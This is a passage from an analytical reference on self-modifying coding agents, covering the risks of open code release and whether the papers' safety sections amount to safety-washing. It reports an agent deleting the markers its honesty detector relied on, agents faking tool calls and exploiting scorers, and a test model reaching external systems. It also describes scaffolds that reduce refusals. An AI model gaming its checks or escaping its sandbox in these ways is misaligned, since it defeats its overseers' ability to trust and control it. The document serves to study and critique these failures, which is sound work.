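| Clear documentation of intended use | Instructions for running the program, but no list of suitable or unsuitable uses |
| No components that grant elevated system access | A suggestion to join the computer's "docker" group if a permission error occurs |

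The researchers kept the parts of the plan that serve reproducibility, but the parts that protect users are harder to find. The README does not mention any guardrails, though the code may contain some. It also omits the ethics statement's advice against running the agents without a sandbox or where security matters, so someone who downloads the code without reading the paper's last pages could easily miss it.

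The suggestion about the "docker" group is a common fix for a common error, but on an ordinary Linux installation, a member of that group can gain full control of the machine through Docker. That power goes to the user's account, and so to the DGM's main program, which runs outside the containers and manages them. Agents inside the containers don't get it, but any fault that let one influence the main program would matter more. This is at most a small departure from the plan, since the researchers were probably thinking of the agents' own permissions.

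The Hyperagents code does more to enforce its limits. Documentation hosted by Mintlify, a platform for software manuals, describes a six-hour limit on each run of the agent that proposes changes. The program stops and deletes the container after every generation, including one that ends in an error. Agents can use the graphics processors only for the robotics tasks. These limits apply by default, and a user has to change the code to avoid them.

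### The case for releasing the code

In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues say they believe two benefits of the research outweigh its dual-use risk: better methods for controlled, auditable self-improvement, and a demonstration of practical safeguards. They don't estimate the benefits or the risk, so this is more a judgment than an argument. Because it concerns the research as a whole, someone could accept it and still think the paper should have been published without the code.

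Reproducibility is a more specific reason to publish. A DGM run on SWE-bench is expensive and depends on many small choices, including which tasks to use and how to pick parents, so other researchers would struggle to check the result from a written description. With the code and logs, they can look for errors without paying for a new run.

The best argument for release is that outsiders have used the code to study the safety of these systems. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* used released systems to test whether agents pick up insecure habits from a manipulated benchmark, and also found the leaked test answers in the agents' containers. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* used the DGM's public functions to show how an archive can keep an outdated, unsafe program in use. Wang, Zhang and Shao audited published runs for tampering. Apart from the builders' own statements, most of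 what is known about the systems' safety comes from such work.

Public code can also correct exaggerated fears. Because the AI Scientist's repository was public, nostalgebraist could show, in a comment on someone else's blog post, that the popular story about the system's time limit was probably wrong. Nostalgebraist did not have to ask for permission to examine the code, and would have had little chance of getting it under a scheme that admitted only established laboratories.

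### How a released scaffold gains from other models

A research group can test an agent only with the models available at the time. People who download the agent can connect it to whatever comes later. Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment themselves, when they took the best agent from the SWE-bench search and replaced its model:

| Model | First agent | Evolved agent | Gain in percentage points |
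|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

The evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on 200 tasks from 19.0% to 59.5%, a gain of 81 solved tasks. This was a larger gain than with the model the agent had evolved on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude model in the first agent's scaffold, so its advantage appeared only with the better tools.

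Some of the improvement also carried over to a different benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The effect was weak in the other direction. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the first agent.

Critics of open release object that nobody can recall a scaffold after publishing it. A stranger may run it with a stronger model than the one its builders may have judged it safe with. The warning in the DGM repository is worded for the models of 2025, but the code will accept later ones with few changes. The transfer experiment did not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues report how many more tasks the evolved agent solved with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not whether it refused harmful requests as often as the first agent did. With SE-Agent, adding lessons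 to the prompt cut a frozen model's refusals by almost half, so the model provider's safety training can't by itself ensure that a released scaffold is safe to run.

The 40.5 points, however, overstate what a misuser gains from the download. Zhang and colleagues made the first agent simple so that improvement would be easy to see, and anyone looking for a capable coding agent in 2025 could have started from a better one. In the researchers' comparison, the evolved agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, and worse than the best closed agents. On Polyglot, it did far better than Aider, a popular open-source coding agent. So the release gave the public one more good scaffold when comparable ones were already free and companies were selling better ones. The scaffold is also now dated, since the Mendel Gödel Machine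 started from a higher Polyglot score than the DGM ever reached.

### Releasing the loop

The search loop stays useful for longer than any scaffold it produces, because a user can run it again with a new model and a new score. Rosser and Foerster reversed a safety score so that it rewarded harmful answers, which shows that whoever writes the evaluator decides what this kind of search optimizes for.

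The DGM's loop gives limited help to someone with unusual aims, because its diagnosis step is written for coding. In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues tried the original DGM on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a robot, and its median score on both was zero. After they rewrote the diagnosis step by hand for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. Someone who wanted to misuse the DGM for such aims would have to do similar work.

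Hyperagents removes much of that work. It scored 0.710 and 0.372 on the same tasks without a handmade diagnosis step, though its advantage over the customised DGM was not statistically significant. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them an unfamiliar job, improving an agent that grades olympiad mathematics. They measured

imp@50 = (test score of the best new agent after 50 attempts) − (test score of the starting agent),

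and kept the part that proposes changes fixed throughout, so that the measure would show how good it already was at improving other agents.

| What they carried over from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the part that proposes changes | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. This is the most worrying result in these papers for open release, because the researchers published the logs and code changes from their runs. Other people can obtain the improvement procedure without paying to develop it, and apply it to a task the researchers never considered.

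The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning to use that format. The head start also mattered less in a longer search. After 200 iterations in which every part could change, agents that began with the earlier improvements scored 0.640 and agents that began without them scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this evidence, a downloaded improvement procedure saves time and money, but a patient user could get about as far without it.

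Open models strengthen the case against release. A company that provides a model online can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can't do this when people run a model on their own machines. With a scaffold that Liu and colleagues evolved, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 93.3% on Polyglot, above their figure for GPT-5, a closed model they estimate is about 117 times larger. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A good scaffold can evidently make up for a weaker model on short programming exercises. If the same is true of harmful work, published scaffolds will be most useful to people whom no provider supervises. Polyglot doesn't test harmful work, and nobody has run that comparison on these systems.

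Misuse of downloaded code would also be hard to detect. A program running on a private computer sends nothing back to its developers, so a long period without reports of misuse would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

### What withholding the code would achieve

The DGM paper contains pseudocode, the prompts and the rule for selecting parents. A competent programmer could build a similar system from these, probably with help from a commercial coding agent. The history of AlphaEvolve suggests that somebody would, since its published description was enough for others to build OpenEvolve within weeks.

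Withholding code still slows down others somewhat. A reimplementation may not work as well as the original, and Google DeepMind also withheld its internal infrastructure. The delay can matter if defenders use the time. But a group that wants to keep others from using a method would also have to withhold its description, and then nobody outside the group could assess its safety claims.

For the systems of 2025, the case for release seems stronger than the case against. The scaffolds were no better than what people could already get, the methods were already public, and outsiders found problems that the builders had missed. The balance is less clear for Hyperagents, whose published improvement procedure works outside coding. It would change again for a loop that retrains its own model, or for one that produces agents much more capable than commercial ones. The argument that a misuser gains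 little depends on the released system being no more capable than existing ones, and builders hope to surpass those.

### Options between full release and secrecy

A group could publish its logs and evaluators but keep the search loop private. Google DeepMind did something close to this with AlphaEvolve when it published checkable results without the program. But a self-modifying agent's complete logs include every change to its code, and anyone can apply those changes in order to rebuild the best agent. Keeping the loop private would stop people from starting new searches, but they could still rebuild the agents that the search had already found.

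Withholding the code would also have blocked some outside safety research. The experiments with a manipulated benchmark had to run the whole systems, because they tested what agents learn as they evolve. But Wang and colleagues' audit needed recorded changes, which logs would provide, and the archive experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* needed the functions that select parents and store scores, which a group could release separately.

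Staged access means giving a system to a few people first and to others later, if at all. OpenAI released larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over several months in 2019 because it was worried about misuse. Google DeepMind invited academics to apply for early access to AlphaEvolve. For a self-modifying agent, the first group could include security researchers who would try to poison its benchmark or defeat its evaluator before the general release. They might have caught a fault like the leak of test answers. The drawback is that the developers choose who tests their system.

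Licence conditions take less effort, but they work only on people who respect licences. The ban on commercial use in Hyperagents may keep a company from building a product on it, but neither its licence nor SICA's forbids anyone to remove the sandbox and run the agents privately. The AI Scientist's disclosure rule addresses a different problem, undeclared AI-written papers. A licence could require a sandbox, but the people who released the code would rarely find out about violations.

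Default sandboxing, the protection in the DGM's release plan, is also easy to remove. It still helps protect users from accidents caused by the agent, since many people will run a program as shipped. It does little against deliberate misuse, because sandboxes aren't meant to protect other people from the user. Mintlify's documentation for Hyperagents also describes the danger as accidental, with the system applying and running changes written by a model that isn't guaranteed to write safe code. To reduce deliberate misuse, builders have to check what the evolved agent will agree to do, for example by testing its refusals with several current models before publishing it. Testing would cost far less than the search that produced the agent, and it would give users a warning based on measurements.

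## Whether the safety sections are substance or safety-washing

The safety sections of papers on self-modifying agents contain few measurements, so readers mostly have to trust the researchers about how safe the experiments were. Critics can therefore easily accuse the researchers of safety-washing, which means presenting work as safer, or as more of a contribution to safety, than it is. The accusation is hard to settle because researchers can safety-wash without writing anything false.

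### Where the term comes from

A well-known early use of the word "safetywashing" is in *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl modelled the word on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped. One example was a company that wanted to train models to use every API (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The word is probably older than the post, since a commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

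Scholl points out that greenwashing can do some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. Similarly, a sandbox can protect a computer while the paper describing it makes the project look better than it is. Evidence that a precaution was real therefore doesn't fully answer the charge of safety-washing.

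A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Beware safety washing* objected to the comparison with greenwashing. The commenter argued that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This is a good reason not to accuse every project whose methods one dislikes of safety-washing. But a reader can still compare a paper's assurances with its own results without a general theory of safety.

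### A test for safety benchmarks

The main study on the subject is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities. It asks whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a developer can train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score, and advertise the gain in capability as progress on safety.

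The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of scores varies most, to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they calculated

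capability correlation = corr(capability score, safety score), taken across the models.

The correlation compares rankings, so 100% would mean that both scores put the models in the same order. The table gives four of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Drawing correct conclusions from sentences written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
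| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated text that gets around refusals | −28.4% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the top two rows look like two more capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. The models they tested are now old and the exact figures may have changed, which is partly why they recommend repeating the test as training methods develop. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

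They suggest three ways safety-washing comes about: work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher may count as safety research by default, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. None of these requires anyone to be insincere.

### Why the same test cannot judge a safety section

Ren and colleagues correlate scores across models to test whether a measure of safety captures anything beyond general progress. A safety section usually has no such score, and consists mostly of statements about what the researchers did and saw, such as that the agents ran in isolated containers. A reader wants to know whether the precautions existed, whether they worked, and whether the researchers' conclusions go further than their evidence.

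The test is more relevant to the claim that self-improvement could make agents safer. If a DGM variant fakes fewer tool calls only because it has become a better agent in general, ordinary engineering would have produced the same gain, and it would be generous to call that a contribution to safety. Zhang and colleagues don't report the coding score of node 96, the variant that reduced faked tool use without gaming the score, so their experiment can't rule out this explanation.

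Researchers could adapt the method to an archive by giving every stored variant the same safety test and correlating the results with the variants' coding scores. Because all the variants use the same frozen model, the correlation would show how changes to the scaffold affect both. A strong positive correlation would suggest that safety is a by-product of better engineering, and a negative one that agents are trading safety for performance. The variants share ancestors, so a standard significance test would exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

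### Four questions to ask

The following questions are this reference's own test of whether a safety section is substantive or safety-washing. They don't come from Ren and colleagues, and nobody has validated them.

1. Can an outsider check the precaution in the code or logs?
2. Did the precaution change the design or cost the researchers anything?
3. Do the researchers report results that reflect badly on their system?
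4. Do they state a condition under which they would stop?

Each question is about something that is hard to fake. An outsider can catch a false statement about code, but not one about how closely somebody watched a screen. A team that gives up performance or money for a precaution probably takes the risk seriously. A team that reports a bad result gives critics material they might never have found. Researchers who set a stopping condition commit to it before they know whether stopping will be inconvenient.

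| | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check it? | Partly. The code and changes are public, but not how often people read them | Partly. The monitoring code is public, but not how closely people used it | Partly. The code sets time limits and deletes containers; human oversight is undocumented | Partly. The rules are exact, but no systematic search of the logs for escape attempts |
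| Did it change the design or cost anything? | A little. Most precautions also served the search or saved computing | Partly. The overseer needs extra model calls, but mainly prevents wasted work | Yes. Agents could not edit the evaluator, which limited self-modification | Yes. Scoring needs a second sandbox, and some changes wait for a person |
| Are bad results reported? | Yes. Faked test results and a gamed detector | Partly. Limits of observability, but no safety test | Partly. The team confirmed a leak that outsiders found, but ran no safety test | Yes. Four exploited scorers, an overspent budget and a scorer with its scale backwards |
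| Is there a condition for stopping? | No. Larger versions "could be" unsafe, with no threshold | Partly. Training the weights would require other safeguards | No. Safeguards may become strained, with no threshold | Partly. Limits can end a run or hold a change, but not end the project |

The answers don't add up to a score, and a "yes" doesn't mean that a precaution is adequate. The Infinity Machine does well partly because Ganesan describes exact rules and admits several failures, so a good result is mainly a sign of a candid account.

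The question of what a team gave up for a precaution is the least fair of the four, because a precaution can protect people even if the team would have taken it anyway. The DGM's archive, frozen weights and fixed parent selection all make it safer, but the search needed the archive and the other two saved computing, so they are weak evidence of how much the builders would give up for safety. Hyperagents provides better evidence, because it kept the evaluator fixed partly for safety, even though this made the system less fully self-modifying.

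None of the four projects has a rule for when to stop the work. Robeyns and colleagues come closest by stating that observability would be inadequate for a version of SICA that trained its own model, which at least identifies where their main argument fails. The DGM paper proposes a component that could halt the rest of the system but doesn't specify what should trigger a halt.

### The DGM's assurances and its own results

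The DGM is the hardest case to judge because its builders published both an embarrassing result and very confident assurances. Zhang and colleagues write in their safety discussion that they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents, but they describe in an appendix how node 114 removed the markers that their detector depended on. Sakana AI's web page calls this change "sabotaging" the detector.

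The assurance is true if read narrowly, so these statements can be reconciled. The change affected nothing outside the experiment and may have been an accident, so "harmful" and "malicious" would both be strong words for it. But a reader who saw only the assurance would not guess that an agent had disabled a check on its own honesty.

The safety discussion in the May 2025 version of the paper cites the experiment on faked tool use as a sign that self-improvement could serve safety, but leaves the gamed score to the appendix. A reader who skips the appendices would see only the favorable part of the result. The web page for general readers presents both parts together, with a picture of the change behind the gamed score, which suggests that the builders weren't trying to hide the problem from the public.

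"No evidence" is also weaker than it sounds when the sample is small. Suppose that the researchers would have noticed any harmful agent, and that the 80 agents in the SWE-bench run were independent of one another. Finding no harmful agents among 80 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%,

or about one agent in 27. The agents were in fact related, so the run says less than this about what another run would produce.

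The search for harmful behaviour can't establish that the work was "never unsafe", because an experiment can be risky even if nothing goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues' case for containment gives good reason to think that serious harm from a DGM run is very unlikely, and I think their conclusion is probably right in practice. They present the claim only as something they are confident of, but "very unlikely to cause harm, for these reasons" would have been better wording.

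The DGM's safety section looks more like overconfidence than safety-washing. A team concerned only with appearances could have left out node 114, and probably nobody would have known. The phrase "novel pathway" on Sakana AI's page is harder to defend, since the evidence for it is one run on three tasks in which the top score was false, though the page also calls the work preliminary.

### What peer review adds

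Zhang and colleagues presented the DGM at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers judged the research worth publishing, but acceptance doesn't show that anyone inspected the sandbox.

ICLR requires all participants to follow its code of ethics but only recommends that papers include an ethics statement. It also encourages reviewers to read appendices and other supplementary material but doesn't require them to. A reviewer could therefore have done the job properly without reading about node 114 or seeing the words "never unsafe", which are both in appendices. For the 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to include a statement about their use of AI, but an ethics statement is still optional.

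The DGM was also reviewed in a year when the usual exchange between authors and reviewers was cut short for every paper. According to ICLR (2026), someone used a weakness in OpenReview, the website that manages the reviews, to collect and publish the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the papers. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset the scores, froze the discussion and gave papers to new area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions. This doesn't imply that anything was wrong with the DGM's acceptance.

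The paper's treatment of safety changed between versions. The claim that the work was "never unsafe" is not in the main safety discussion of the May 2025 version, but it appears in an appendix to the March 2026 version called "Additional Safety Discussion". The ethics statement, which warns about dual use and running the agents without a sandbox, seems to have been added for the conference format. If so, the conference's request led to some useful advice even though it was optional.

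The account of node 114 is almost the same in both versions, so the more confident wording doesn't reflect a new result from that experiment. It is also unclear who prompted the additions. The March text came after January 26, 2026, the date by which ICLR aimed to send out its decisions, but the researchers may have made the changes at any time and for their own reasons.

A compulsory statement might not do much better. In a reply to Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, later one of Ren's co-authors, recommended "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire on which researchers who claim that their paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe must explain how. A researcher can nearly always think of some unlikely situation in which a paper would help, so a compulsory form could lead researchers to write more about safety without improving it. A request for facts that outsiders can check, such as the network settings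 or the share of changes that a person read, would be harder to satisfy with good prose.

### How a safety case differs

Engineers in safety-critical industries already have a more demanding format, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition requires three things that most safety sections lack: a claim precise enough to dispute, the conditions under which it holds, and some idea of how much risk is acceptable.

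In a safety case for the DGM, researchers might claim that one run of 80 iterations, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 inside containers with specified settings, is acceptably unlikely to affect anything outside them. The evidence could include the settings, the results of deliberate attempts to break out, and a record of who read which changes and when. The researchers would also list what would invalidate the argument, such as a stronger model or a new network connection. Anyone who downloaded the code and connected a newer model would then know the original assurance no longer applied.

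Zhang and colleagues' safety discussion contains much of what this requires, but they don't show which precaution guards against which danger, or how well the argument would hold up if a precaution failed. They also don't report trying to break out of their own sandbox, which would have been the most direct evidence for their central premise.

The definition refers to deployment, but a self-modifying agent, or a model in training or testing, can cause problems long before that. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI then tightened its sandboxing and network access, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. For systems like these, developers need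 to make the argument before a run starts and, if something unexpected happens, make it again before letting the run continue.

The company gave something up by pausing, so the pause counts as substance by the test above, though it came after the incident. A condition for pausing written in advance would have been better evidence of caution, since a company that decides case by case can also decide not to stop.

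Safety cases can also become safety-washing. Developers usually write them about their own systems, and a long, well-organised document can look more convincing than its evidence justifies. The four questions apply to a safety case as much as to a two-paragraph safety section, especially the question of whether outsiders can check the facts.

### Whether small projects should carry the burden

Academic researchers can reasonably reply that these expectations are out of proportion for small studies. A university group with one experiment doesn't have a safety department. It also didn't build the language model, which would be the source of most of the danger, and the model's provider has already tested it. If every small study needed a full safety case, fewer people outside the large companies could work on these systems, and outsiders have made some of the most useful safety findings about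 them.

Current proposals for regulation partly support this reply. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national rules that are "capability-based", so that duties depend on what a system can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as defined in an American law, the TFAIA, and models that pose "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. A research group that builds a scaffold around somebody else's model would probably fall outside most such duties. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how these rules are written, but it is still sensible to base duties on capability.

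The same principle also limits the academics' reply, because a small team can rent a very strong model by the hour. The danger then depends on the model and what the agent can access, not on the size of the team.

A limited budget is a good reason to skip some precautions but a poor reason to leave out basic safety reporting. Having a person read every change in a DGM run would have raised its cost by roughly a third, which is a lot for a university group. Reporting the container's settings, the number of changes a person read and any failures would take an afternoon. The Infinity Machine is the work of one independent researcher, yet its account of what went wrong is among the most detailed for these systems.

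A stopping condition would take even less work. Zhang and colleagues could have decided beforehand to pause the experiment on faked tool use whenever a variant deleted the markers they had told it to keep. A text search for the markers in each new variant would have flagged node 114 before it ran.
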